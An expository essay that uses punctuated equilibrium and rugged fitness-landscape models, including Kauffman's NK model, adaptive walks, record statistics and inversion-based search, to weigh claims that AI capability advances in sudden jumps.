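# Punctuated equilibrium on rugged landscapes and the prospect of sudden jumps in AI capability

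## The question and the terms it needs

Punctuated equilibrium is a pattern in which long periods of little change alternate with short periods of rapid change. The palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould introduced the term in 1972 to describe the history of species in the fossil record. Scholars of organisations and technology later borrowed it, and writers on artificial intelligence have done so more recently. Applied to AI, the pattern implies that the abilities of the best systems will change little or not at all for long periods and then improve suddenly. If so, a year of little progress is poor evidence that the next year will also bring little.

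Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) argue at length in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* that AI has advanced by punctuated equilibrium. They divide its history since 1943 into five eras, separated by the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the collapse of expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules) in the 1980s, the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Within the last era they mark further breaks at GPT-3, ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The careers charity 80,000 Hours instead sees gradual progress in the recent part of this history. It writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* that AI has "neither gone to the moon nor has it hit a wall" but has become a bit more useful every month for years.

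A list of eras cannot settle this question, because dividing any history into periods creates boundaries. A conference or product launch may mark a boundary, but it doesn't measure what machines could do before and after.

### Landscapes and local peaks

Most of the models build on an image from 1932, when the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured the possible gene combinations of a species as a surface. Its height stood for fitness, roughly a combination's success at leaving offspring. As Dietrich and Skipper recount in their history of the metaphor, Wright borrowed from topographical maps, so good combinations appear as peaks and bad ones as valleys. More generally, a fitness landscape is a map that gives every possible design a score and shows which designs are one change apart. The designs can be enzymes, aircraft wings or recipes for training a neural network.

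The roughness of the surface depends on how the parts interact. For example, a design with two switches might score 5 with both off, 3 with only the first on, 4 with only the second on, and 9 with both on. The design with both switches off is a local peak, because no single change improves it. An adaptive walk, a search that tries changes one at a time and keeps only improvements, will stay at 5 forever if it starts there, although 9 is two steps away. Wright thought genes behaved much like these switches, and the chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape* traces the hilliness of his surface to genes that help in one combination and do harm in another. A landscape with many local peaks is called rugged, and Wright's central problem was how a species on a low peak could reach a higher one.

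On a rugged landscape, a population climbs to the nearest peak and stops, which gives a simple account of stasis. When something moves it to a new slope, it improves quickly. In *The many ways toward punctuated evolution*, a 2024 review co-written with Eldredge, Duran-Nebreda, Vidiella and colleagues describe this route but warn against trusting a contour map of the landscape. Real genetic spaces have a great many dimensions, regions that look far apart can be close, and many different genotypes can produce the same organism. A population that looks trapped on the map may therefore have ways out that the map cannot show. Stuart Kauffman's NK model, a random landscape with adjustable ruggedness, makes the idea precise enough for calculations.

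### What the fossil theory says

In *Punctuated Equilibria*, Eldredge and Gould argued that many of the sudden breaks in the fossil record are real, whereas palaeontologists in Darwin's tradition had blamed them on missing rock. Most biologists at the time held that a new species begins when a small population becomes isolated at the edge of its species' range. Such a population changes fast while it adapts to local conditions, and then settles. If it later spreads into its ancestors' territory, the fossils there will show the old form followed suddenly by the new one, with nothing in between.

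One of their two worked examples is *Phacops rana*, a trilobite from the Devonian seas of North America. In rocks from the shallow interior seas, its eyes have 18 vertical rows of lenses for a long span, then 17, then 15. Eldredge found populations with mixed counts only twice, both in the marginal basin to the east. He inferred that the change happened there, quickly and in a small area, and that the interior rocks record only the arrival of trilobites with fewer rows.

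Punctuated equilibrium does not require a giant mutation. Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit*, describe it as a rapid succession of regular mutations that looks instantaneous only on a geological scale. Gould and Eldredge make the same qualification in their second paper, *Punctuated equilibria: the tempo and mode of evolution reconsidered* (1977), where they call speciation "geologically instantaneous, even if tolerably continuous in ecological time". Confusion on this point comes partly from the word "gradual", which can mean either change by small steps or change at a slow, even pace, a distinction Theobald (2001) draws in *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)*. Punctuated equilibrium denies that evolution is gradual only in the second sense.

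Critics say Gould did not always keep punctuated equilibrium separate from the idea of large mutations. Around 1980 he wondered in print whether the first jaws might have arisen in a single step. Why Evolution Is True's *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis* (2021) treats that idea as a part of the theory from which Gould and Eldredge later retreated. Theobald replies that they never formally tied the theory to large mutations. The dispute is more about what Gould said than about the theory, which works without such mutations. Likewise, a burst of AI progress could consist entirely of ordinary improvements arriving close together, so a forecaster can expect bursts without expecting one enormous discovery.

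The fossil record fits punctuated equilibrium only in part. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues cite a survey of 251 cases in which only about 5% showed sustained change in one direction. The rest divided roughly evenly between stasis and random walks, in which a trait changes with no preferred direction. Steady trends are therefore rare, but strict stasis accounts for only about half the cases. It is even less certain that change usually happens when a new species forms; Theobald calls that evidence mixed.

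Duran-Nebreda and colleagues want to reserve "punctuated equilibria" for the theory about species and call the step-like pattern "punctuated evolution". Writers on technology mostly ignore such distinctions. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026), a study of electronic components, uses the older term for performance benchmarks that persist and then advance in concentrated steps. The AI claim can be tested using this sense of the term, which describes a pattern without specifying its cause.

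### Three ways to plot the same history

For a task with a numerical score, the frontier after *n* attempts is the best score so far, max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), where *x*ₙ is the score of the *n*th attempt. An attempt that improves on the frontier is a record. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) uses these definitions and puts the number of attempts on the horizontal axis. M'Hamdi and Jeong use calendar years instead. A third choice is effort, measured in money, hours of work or, in AI, compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a system).

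The choice can decide the answer. Here is an invented project that starts with a best score of 10.

| End of year | Total attempts | Total compute | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 13 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 14 |
| 5 | 2,040 | 240 | 34 |
| 6 | 2,140 | 250 | 35 |

Progress is a model case of punctuated equilibrium when plotted by calendar year, with four nearly flat years, a leap of 20 points, and then near-stasis again. It is a straight line when plotted against compute, rising one point for every 10 units. It slows down when plotted against attempts, because each point took 10 attempts at first and 100 later. The project had a larger budget and a cheaper way of running trials in year 5, but no breakthrough.

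Progress that slows when measured in attempts can also look steady over calendar time. Suppose every attempt is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. The *n*th draw is then the best so far with probability 1/*n*, and the expected number of records after *n* draws is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which grows like the natural logarithm of *n*. The plateaus between records therefore get longer when measured in attempts. But if the total number of attempts doubles every year, the logarithm rises by about 0.7 each year, and so does the expected number of records.

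Models of evolution count mutations or generations, but a government preparing for a sudden jump in AI capability wants a date. Any argument from biology to AI that predicts a date therefore needs an estimate of how fast attempts and spending are growing, which a fitness landscape doesn't provide.

### Jumps, changes of slope and steep rises

Baciak and colleagues offer one piece of numerical evidence. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of AI tests into one scale, has a breakpoint near April 2024, when the frontier's rate of improvement rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. They take this as independent support for punctuated equilibrium.

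The rise from 8 to 15 points a year is a change of slope, however, and a frontier that was already gaining 8 points a year was not in stasis. A jump lifts the frontier above its old trend, after which progress may continue at the old rate. If the index had jumped by 14 points and then returned to gaining 8 a year, it would have stayed 14 points above the old trend indefinitely. The change of slope puts it 7 points above that trend after one year, 14 after two and 35 after five. The jump gives less warning, but the change of slope has the larger effect after two years. Studies of past technologies measure a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivered at once.

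A one-off jump in capability and a steeper trend can occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted rival curves to four measures of capability, and on three of them the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and for the rest. The reasoning models had a one-off gain in level and a trend two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, so the results can also be explained without a break in the trend.

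A steep but continuous rise can easily be mistaken for a jump. *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (MIT FutureTech, 2026) uses the phrase "crashing waves" for surges in which models go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. Such a surge can happen without a leap in the underlying ability. Suppose the chance of success is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where *x* is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the task, and ability rises steadily by 2 every year. Starting from *x* = −3, yearly tests give success rates of about 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. Someone who tested only in the first and last years would see the rise from 5% to 95% but miss the gradual progress between them.

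Epoch AI notes that sampling can also mislead because more frequent model releases can look like faster progress. It checked its results on a version of the data that filled in the days between record-setting releases. M'Hamdi and Jeong hold that anyone applying the term to capabilities must first specify the attribute, the performance benchmark and the time resolution. They also distinguish when a technical benchmark moves from when a population of users or products changes. Two of the turning points in Baciak and colleagues' account are the launch of ChatGPT and the January 2025 release by the Chinese company DeepSeek that upset assumptions about cost. Both matter there chiefly because they rearranged the market, which can change within weeks even when the most advanced models hardly improve.

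### Three questions for the evidence

Flat stretches ended by jumps are weak evidence of punctuation on their own, because a plot of the best score so far cannot fall and is always flat between records. Even if every attempt had the same small chance of setting a record, about one wait in twenty would last more than three times the average by luck alone. To support punctuation, the flat stretches have to exceed what a baseline like this would produce on a stated axis, and the gains that end them have to be large compared with the earlier trend.

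Does the length of a plateau, or the state of the search, predict when the next jump will come or how big it will be? If every attempt has the same chance of success, the expected wait is the same after ten failures as after ten thousand, so a jump is never due, though people who expect one after a lull often reason as if it were. But in 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks, from superconductors to programming contests, Yin and Wang find that the longer a task has gone without a record, the more further attempts the next one tends to need. Information about the surroundings may not help much either. When M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict advances in 204 capabilities of electronic components, data on the mix of products and the competing manufacturers did not improve on forecasts from the frontier's own history. Even a good forecast of when the next record will come may carry no information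 about its size.

Does the pattern come from the process the model assumes? The evolutionary models rely on selection acting on blind variation, meaning changes made without information about which are likely to help. Engineers, however, have theories, read each other's papers and choose what to try. The invented project above produced a perfect plateau and leap through a change of budget alone, with no local peak. Even for fossils, Duran-Nebreda and colleagues observe, the rival explanations share so many processes that the evidence rarely confirms one over another. A forecaster still needs to distinguish the causes in order to know what to watch. If local peaks cause the plateaus, the sign is a rare change that alters many parts of a design at once, whereas next year's spending plans are a better guide if the cause is budgets.

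## What search on an NK landscape predicts

In Kauffman's NK model, a design has *N* parts, each either off (0) or on (1). There are 2ᴺ possible designs, and two of them are neighbours if they differ in a single part. A design's fitness is the average of the contributions of its *N* parts. Each part's contribution depends on its own state and the states of *K* other parts. For each part, the modeller draws a random number for each of the 2ᴷ⁺¹ combinations of these states, and the landscape stays fixed after that.

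*K* controls the ruggedness because switching one part replaces the contribution of every part that depends on it. At *K* = 0, only one of the *N* contributions changes, so neighbours have similar scores. At *K* = *N* − 1, all of them change, so neighbours' scores are unrelated. Kauffman and Levin's *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (1987) worked out the theory of this fully random extreme. Kauffman and Edward Weinberger published the version with adjustable *K* two years later.

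### A landscape with three parts

With *N* = 3 and *K* = 0, each part has two possible contributions, one when it is off and one when it is on. Suppose these are 0.3 and 0.6 for part 1, 0.7 and 0.1 for part 2, and 0.2 and 0.8 for part 3. With *K* = 2, each part's contribution depends on the state of all three parts, so each part has eight possible contributions, for a total of 24. The table shows an invented draw for both cases. The design 101 has parts 1 and 3 on and part 2 off.

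| Design | Contributions, *K* = 0 | Fitness, *K* = 0 | Contributions, *K* = 2 | Fitness, *K* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 001 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 010 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.60 (peak) |
| 011 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 101 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.70 (peak) | 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.80 (peak) |
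| 110 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 111 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.70 |

At *K* = 0 every uphill route ends at 101. An adaptive walk that starts at 010 might switch part 3 on, then part 2 off, then part 1 on, raising its fitness from 0.20 to 0.40, then 0.60, then 0.70.

At *K* = 2 there are two peaks, and which one a walk reaches can depend on chance. Suppose a walk starts at 100, with a fitness of 0.20. If it tries changing part 1 first, it moves to 000 (0.50) and then to 010 (0.60), where it stops because all three neighbours have lower fitness (0.50, 0.30 and 0.10). If it tries part 3 first, it reaches the best design, 101, in one step. A search stuck at 010 could escape by switching on parts 1 and 3 together, which leads to 111 (0.70), one step from the best design, but an adaptive walk changes only one part at a time.

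### How many peaks there are and how high they stand

At *K* = 0 each part has a better state regardless of the other parts' states, so there is exactly one peak, and a walk reaches it in at most *N* steps. At *K* = *N* − 1 a design and its *N* neighbours have *N* + 1 independent scores. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so a design is a peak with probability 1/(*N* + 1), and the expected number of peaks is 2ᴺ/(*N* + 1). For *N* = 20 that is about 50,000 peaks among a million designs.

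The number of peaks between these extremes depends on which parts interact. It is simplest to calculate when the parts are divided into blocks of *K* + 1 and interact only within their own block. Nowak and Krug (2015) solve this case exactly in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*. Each block is a small random landscape with 2ᴷ⁺¹/(*K* + 2) peaks on average, and multiplying the averages for all the blocks gives the average total. A landscape with twenty parts then has on average about 18 peaks at *K* = 1, 800 at *K* = 4 and 8,700 at *K* = 9.

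*Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) shows that the choice of interacting partners matters, although Kauffman thought it made almost no difference. The number of peaks grows at different rates for different interaction patterns, even when *K* is large. The paper also points out that measured landscapes are less rugged than the fully random one, so the results for *K* = *N* − 1 describe a limiting case that real systems only partly approach.

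More interaction also lowers the average peak when *N* is large. If the contributions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average peak at *K* = 0 is 2/3 for any *N*, because each part takes the better of two draws. At *K* = *N* − 1, a peak is the best of *N* + 1 scores, and each score is an average of *N* random numbers, so it is seldom far from 1/2. The average peak is about 0.57 for *N* = 100 and 0.51 for *N* = 10,000. Kauffman and Levin saw the same decline in simulated gene networks, where a random network scored about 0.5. After 100 generations of search by large random changes, networks of 20 genes had reached 0.88, but networks of 100 genes had reached only 0.67.

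In *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model* (1999), Solow, Burnetas and colleagues attribute this decline to the model's mathematical assumptions and argue that evolution need not suffer from it. Also, a search doesn't usually end on an average peak. In Nowak and Krug's simulations with 256 parts, the height that walks reached rose with *K* to a maximum at a rather small *K*, then fell. A little interaction helps because it creates some peaks higher than the single peak of a smooth landscape.

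### Why improvement slows down

On the fully random landscape, a randomly chosen neighbour is an improvement with probability *q*, the share of all designs that are better than the current one. The expected wait for an improvement is therefore 1/*q* trials. The improvement is equally likely to be any of the better designs, so on average it leaves half as many designs above it. Halving *q* doubles the expected wait. A search that begins at the middle rank waits about 2 trials for its first improvement, then 4, 8 and 16 for the next three.

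The walk ends when no neighbour is better. A design has about *qN* better neighbours, and this number drops below one after roughly log₂ *N* halvings. Kauffman and Levin therefore estimate that a walk takes about log₂ *N* steps, or 10 steps when *N* is 1,000. They call this an upper bound because the calculation ignores chance variation around the average. The exact mean grows like the natural logarithm of *N*, which gives about 7 steps for the same *N*.

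The length of a walk depends on how it chooses among improvements. On a fully random landscape, Nowak and Krug report, a greedy walk that always moves to the best neighbour takes about 1.7 steps on average, however large *N* is, and ends higher than a walk that accepts any improvement. But when each part's partners are chosen at random and *K* has a suitable intermediate value, walks that always take the smallest improvement end highest. Natural selection favours larger improvements without always picking the largest. Neidhart and Krug (2011), in *Adaptive walks and extreme value theory*, find that the length of such a walk still grows logarithmically with *N*, with a multiplier that depends on how common very high scores are.

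Walks this short occur in the extreme case. If *K* stays fixed while *N* grows, the walk length grows in proportion to *N*, because the search can improve each group of interacting parts more or less separately. With 1,000 parts in blocks of eight, Nowak and Krug's approximation gives about 260 steps instead of 7. A technology whose parts interact only in small groups could therefore keep improving for a long time before reaching a peak.

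Kauffman and Levin compared the logarithmic estimate with how antibodies improve during an infection. The relevant stretch of an antibody gene has about 1,000 single-letter variants, so the estimate predicts at most about 10 improvements. Biologists had typically counted six to eight changes, which is encouraging but weak evidence for the estimate. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, objects that nobody had checked whether those antibodies had reached a peak. The immune system also raises the mutation rate in these genes about a millionfold, so they are a poor sample of evolution in general.

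### Records among independent attempts

Independent draws from one fixed distribution never run out, unlike the neighbours of a design. The *n*th draw is a record, meaning the best so far, with probability 1/*n*, because all *n* draws are equally likely to be the best. Adding these probabilities gives an average of about ln *n* + 0.58 records in *n* draws. The first thousand draws therefore produce about 7.5 records on average, and the next 999,000 produce about 7 more.

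The same argument gives the waiting times. The best of the first *n* attempts is still the best after *m* attempts with probability *n*/*m*. A design that leads after 1,000 attempts has an even chance of still leading after 2,000 and a one-in-ten chance of still leading after 10,000. A new record is certain to come eventually, but the average wait for it is infinite because extremely long waits are too common for the average to be finite.

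After *n* attempts, the next attempt sets a record with probability 1/(*n* + 1), whether the last record came one attempt ago or 900 attempts ago.

The size of the next record depends on the upper tail of the fitness distribution. In an NK landscape with many parts, fitness is an average of many random numbers, so it nearly follows a normal distribution, and gains shrink as the frontier rises. When the frontier is two standard deviations above the mean, the next record beats it by 0.37 standard deviations on average. When the frontier is at four standard deviations, the average gain is 0.23. If fitness followed an exponential distribution instead, the average gain would stay constant, and with a heavier tail it would grow. Expecting late records to be large therefore requires an assumption about the tail, which counting past records can't test.

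### Long jumps

Kauffman and Levin apply similar arithmetic to searches that change many parts at once. Near neighbours usually have similar scores, but the similarity fades with distance. They compare this to the Alps, where moving one metre hardly changes the altitude and moving 50 kilometres could take you to almost any altitude. A long jump changes so many parts that the new score is practically unrelated to the old one. Such a search can't get stuck on a local peak, because every design is within reach. It still slows down, because the expected wait doubles after each improvement. They estimate about log₂ *G* improvements in *G* generations.

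Their simulated gene networks matched the estimate closely. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, a search with 100 cities found about 0.8 improvements per doubling of the generations, compared with the predicted one. Some shortfall is expected because the estimate treats every step as average and so misses the occasional very long wait. The ln *n* law includes such waits and gives 0.69 improvements per doubling.

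Long jumps were also inefficient in the long run. When each trial swapped only one pair of cities, the tours improved quickly but stopped after about 60 improvements. Searches with two or three swaps per trial kept improving the tours, but four swaps were slower than three, and full long jumps were slower still. Kauffman and Levin argue that long jumps are inefficient because they make no use of the good hill that the search has already found.

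Kauffman and Levin combine the two kinds of search into an account that somewhat resembles punctuated equilibrium. At the start, half of all designs are better than the current one, and long jumps bring the largest gains. As these become rare, small steps take over and the search climbs the nearest hill. At the top it stalls until a long jump happens to land on the side of a higher hill, and then it climbs again. This does produce a burst after stasis, but each wait is typically more than twice as long as the one before. Kauffman and Levin suggest that technologies develop in a similar way. Their example, for which they offer no data, is the bicycle. There were many ways to make a better bicycle than the first crude one, and later inventors found it hard to make even minor improvements.

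### When a population is trapped

An adaptive walk moves one design at a time, whereas a population contains many variants at once. Jain and Krug (2006), in *Deterministic and stochastic regimes of asexual evolution on rugged fitness landscapes*, calculate how much this helps on a fully random landscape. In a population of *P* individuals, where each part has a chance *μ* of mutating per generation, a particular variant *d* changes away appears about *Pμ*ᵈ times per generation. This number falls to one at *d* = ln *P*/|ln *μ*|, which measures how many changes ahead the population can search.

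For a virus population of a million with *μ* = 10⁻³, the reach is two changes. For a million *E. coli* bacteria with *μ* = 10⁻¹⁰, it is 0.6. A population whose reach covers all *N* parts always finds the best design. A population with a reach between one and *N* climbs predictably to the best design within its reach, then stays there until a rarer mutation occurs. If the reach is below one, chance determines the route from the start, and a population that produces few mutants performs an adaptive walk. Population growth extends the reach very slowly, and a population of a million would have to grow to a trillion to double its reach at the same mutation rate.

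The time a population takes to escape a peak can vary widely, even with the same landscape and starting point. Jain and Krug ran three simulations with 16,384 individuals and only 64 possible designs. All three began with the same climb. One population then moved to a higher peak after about 1,000 generations, another escaped its peak through a double mutation, and the third was still on its peak when the simulation stopped at generation 10,000.

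A population can escape a local peak without all its members passing through a valley. At any time a few individuals carry a harmful mutation, and one of them may acquire a second mutation that more than makes up for the first. The expected wait is very roughly 1/(*Pμ*²*N*) generations. That is about 1,000 generations in the simulations just described, but nearly 10 billion for 1,024 individuals with 15 parts and *μ* = 10⁻⁷. A population ten times as large cuts the wait by a factor of ten, and a mutation rate ten times as high cuts it by a factor of a hundred. But very high mutation rates keep damaging good designs. With 15 parts and *μ* = 0.01, the population's average fitness stays about 14% below that of the best design.

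A peak that permanently traps a small search can therefore delay a large one only briefly. If research resembles this process at all, a field that runs many more attempts in parallel should escape its plateaus sooner, even if its ideas don't improve.

Jain and Krug also find steps in the average fitness of an unlimited population, which contains every design from the first generation onwards. The better designs start out extremely rare, and the average jumps when one of them becomes the most common. The best design available never changes, so the jumps reflect only changes in how common each design is.

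### Climbs that are too long to finish

In the cases so far, search stopped improving because it reached a peak. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) describes another way for local search to fail, in which the climb to any peak takes exponentially many steps. Kaznatcheev proved in 2013 that this can happen on NK landscapes with *K* as low as 2. On some of them, every uphill path from certain starting points to a peak has at least 2ᶜᴺ steps, where *c* is a positive constant.

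He also has a broader result, which covers processes that don't move uphill one change at a time. Most computer scientists accept, though nobody has proved, that some problems of finding a local optimum have no efficient solution. If they are right, no efficient process of any kind, including evolution with sexual reproduction, can find a local peak on every NK landscape with *K* = 2.

A landscape can be this hard to climb even if it has only one peak. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) gives an example built by adding two parts at a time. After each addition, the walk completes the old climb, changes one new part, makes an equally long climb back through the old parts, and changes the other new part. A climb of *k* steps therefore becomes one of 2(*k* + 1). A search that always takes the best single change needs 2,046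 steps with 20 parts and more than two quadrillion with 100, even though the peak differs from the starting point in only two parts. Landscapes of this type always have a short uphill path to the peak, as *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) explains, but the search cannot identify it.

A record of tiny gains can therefore mean that the search is at a peak, where no single change helps, or on a very long climb, where some change always helps. On such a climb the best score keeps rising slowly, although the summit is out of reach in practice. A graph of the best score may not distinguish the two cases, but an engineer could do so by checking whether small modifications still bring improvements.

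These are constructed worst cases. When the tables are random, typical walks are short. Kaznatcheev studies worst cases because he sees no empirical or theoretical justification for any particular random distribution, but real landscapes may be easier than his examples. The length of a climb also depends on which parts interact. *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints* (Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons, 2019) proves that climbs stay fairly short when each part has two states, parts interact in pairs, and the network of interactions has no loops. With 100 such parts, no uphill path can be longer than 5,050 steps.

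A slightly more tangled network removes this protection. Kaznatcheev and Volgering construct a landscape on which all uphill paths from a chosen starting point are exponentially long, although someone working through the design from one end to the other would never need to consider more than four parts at a time. A designer who knows which parts interact can find the best design efficiently with an algorithm that uses this structure, so the difficulty is specific to step-by-step improvement.

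Telescopic Turnip's blog post *The computational complexity of progress* applies Kaznatcheev's idea to technology. It describes the laser as the result of a hard but straightforward series of steps. It compares developing neural networks to escaping a labyrinth, which became possible only because video games had created a market for cheap graphics chips. The post doesn't measure how strongly the parts of either technology interacted, so the contrast is only an illustration. The neural network example also weakens the analogy with a fixed landscape, because the chips came from another industry and changed which designs were worth trying.

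### No second burst without an addition

With random tables and one change at a time, the NK model predicts quick early gains, then longer and longer waits, and finally a halt. It does not by itself predict a later leap, because nothing in it restarts a search that has reached a peak. The escapes described by Kauffman and Levin and by Jain and Krug require either changing many parts at once or a population in which some less fit variants survive. Other models add rare structural changes to make escape possible. Anyone who forecasts a sudden advance in AI from the ruggedness of the landscape is relying on some such mechanism, and needs separate evidence of how often it occurs.

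## Models in which long stasis ends in a burst

An adaptive walk on a fixed NK landscape climbs once and stops. Researchers have modelled several ways for improvement to resume after a long pause. The four below rely on rare changes to many parts, long waits for a rare improvement, drift among equally good designs, and disturbance by neighbours. All four can produce long plateaus and sudden rises, but they differ in when a rise comes and how large it is.

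### Rare changes to many parts

Trujillo, Banse and Beslon (2021), in *Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes*, added a second kind of change to NK walks, a structural change that alters many parts at once. They modelled it on chromosomal inversions, in which a stretch of DNA turns back to front. An inversion in the model reverses the order of a run of adjacent parts and switches each part to its opposite state. For example, the run 1101 becomes 1011 when reversed and then 0100 when switched, so its first and last parts have changed. On average, an inversion changes about half the parts in its run, or about 13 parts in a design of 50 if the run's endpoints are chosen at random.

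The main experiment used one landscape with *N* = 50 and *K* = 20, where each part interacted with the 20 parts next to it. A hundred adaptive walks started from the same random design, and each tried 200,000 changes. When the walks could change only one part at a time, all of them made their last improvement before step 1,000. When one change in ten was an inversion, some walks still got stuck early, but the latest improvements came almost 30 times later than they did without inversions. Some of these walks ended on peaks with a fitness between 0.68 and 0.73, which no walk without inversions had reached.

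Trujillo and colleagues describe one walk in detail.

| Step | What happened | Steps since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | The opening climb by single-part changes ended | |
| 789 | An inversion improved the design | 723 |
| 899 | A single-part change improved it again | 110 |
| 28,735 | An inversion set off a run of single-part improvements | 27,836 |
| 36,073 | Another inversion led to further gains | 7,338 |

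The run that began at step 28,735 contained about as many single-part improvements as the opening climb, and the late phase raised fitness by more than that climb had. The inversion at step 789 led to only one further improvement before the long plateau. An inversion can therefore lead to many further improvements or almost none, depending on where it lands.

The plateau is long because the walk rarely tries any particular inversion. There are 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible inversions, and one step in ten tries one, so a particular inversion comes up once in 24,500 steps on average, while a particular single-part change comes up about once in 56. A walk therefore tests all its small changes quickly and then waits for the large ones. If only one inversion could improve the design, the average wait would be 24,500 steps, close to this walk's actual wait of 27,836.

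The walk accepts only improvements, so waiting longer does not bring the next burst any closer. The design at step 28,734 was the same as at step 900.

Bursts also eventually run out. After about 200,000 steps without an improvement, a walk would have tried nearly every inversion, and if none helps, it is at a dead end. Trujillo and colleagues argue that long genomes allow virtually unlimited exploration because the number of inversions grows with the square of *N*. But more inversions also take longer to test, so this argument supports later bursts but not frequent ones.

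More ruggedness doesn't always produce clearer punctuation. Trujillo and colleagues ran another experiment in which one change in a hundred was an inversion, with 100 walks of two million steps at each of six values of *K*. At *K* = 2 and *K* = 10, a quiet period lasting until roughly step 10,000 separated the opening climb from later activity. The quiet period began to fade at about *K* = 20 and had almost vanished at *K* = 40. On a very rugged landscape, an inversion usually lands on the side of another minor peak, so each burst contains fewer improvements and successful inversions occur throughout the walk. Bursts were largest at intermediate values of *K*, since the gains at *K* = 2 were small.

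*Getting higher on rugged landscapes*, a later paper by Trujillo, Banse and Beslon (2022), measures how much inversions improve the final result. They first counted the designs reachable in one step. A design with ten parts has 10 such neighbours if only single-part changes are possible, and between 45 and 91 with inversions, depending on its pattern of 0s and 1s. They then compared walks on landscapes with 100 parts, averaging 100 walks for each setting. The table gives the average final fitness at the value of *K* where each kind of walk did best, and at the random extreme.

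| Interacting parts | Single-part changes | Inversions |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent parts | 0.707 (*K* = 2) | 0.747 (*K* = 4) |
| Randomly chosen parts | 0.722 (*K* = 5) | 0.732 (*K* = 4) |
| All parts (*K* = 99) | 0.579 | 0.610 |

Inversions helped most when interacting parts were adjacent, because an inversion could then rearrange one group of them without changing the rest. When interacting parts were scattered at random, the two kinds of walk finished at nearly the same height for most values of *K* up to about 40.

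Trujillo and colleagues found that inversions make the landscape rougher, because an inversion usually changes the score more than a single-part change does. By their measure, a landscape with *K* = 1 is about as rough for inversions as one with *K* = 50 is for single-part changes. Inversions help because they offer more designs to choose from. At *K* = 99, the average peak is about 0.57 with 100 neighbours and would rise to about 0.61 with 5,000. Both figures are close to the heights that the two kinds of walk reached, which fits this explanation.

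The structural changes don't have to be large. When Trujillo and colleagues limited the length of inversions, they found that inverting runs of up to 16 parts out of 100 gave most of the gain. If technologies behave like this, changing one subsystem could restart progress without a redesign of the whole. Some models of technology similarly distinguish rare radical innovations from frequent incremental ones.

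### Waiting for a rare improvement

A long plateau doesn't require a local peak. In the model of Bakhtin and colleagues, improvements are possible throughout the plateau but rarely occur. It follows a population of constant size *N*, where *N* now counts individuals instead of parts. Each newborn replaces a randomly chosen individual, and fitter individuals reproduce faster. The model groups similar genotypes into types and treats all members of a type as equally fit.

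Suppose one type has taken over the population. Almost every mutation from it is harmful or useless, but *k* other types within reach are fitter. Mathematicians call such a state a saddle point. On a mountain pass the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, and in the same way the population is stable against inferior mutants and unstable against superior ones. A transition takes place in three steps:

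1. An individual mutates into each of the *k* better types at a rate λ per generation. The whole population produces better mutants at a rate of *kλN*, so the average wait for one is 1/(*kλN*) generations.
2. The new mutant often leaves no lasting descendants, simply by chance. The population must then wait for another.
3. If its descendants become numerous enough to escape this danger, they take over in a time of order ln *N*/*s*, where *s* is their advantage in fitness.

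In a population of a million individuals with one better type available (*k* = 1), λ = 10⁻¹¹ and an advantage of 5%, the average wait is 100,000 generations. The takeover then lasts about 13.8/0.05 = 276 generations, and the new type's share grows from 10% to 90% in about 88 of them. Although the replacement is smooth, samples taken every 10,000 generations would probably show only the old type and then the new one.

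The plateau lasts longer than 1/(*kλN*), which is only the average wait for a better mutant to appear. In this model, a single mutant with a 5% advantage has about a 4.8% chance of founding a lasting lineage. On average, 21 such mutants appear for every one that succeeds, so the expected wait for success is about 2.1 million generations.

Ten times as many individuals would cut the wait for a successful mutant to a tenth but lengthen its takeover by only 17%. With ten billion individuals, such a mutant would appear every 210 generations and need about 460 to take over, so successive improvements would overlap and the plateaus would disappear. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore restrict their result to cases in which better mutants appear much less often than the population can absorb them. They expect exceptions when mutation rates rise under stress, when microbes multiply rapidly, and when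 a changed environment makes many mutations useful at once.

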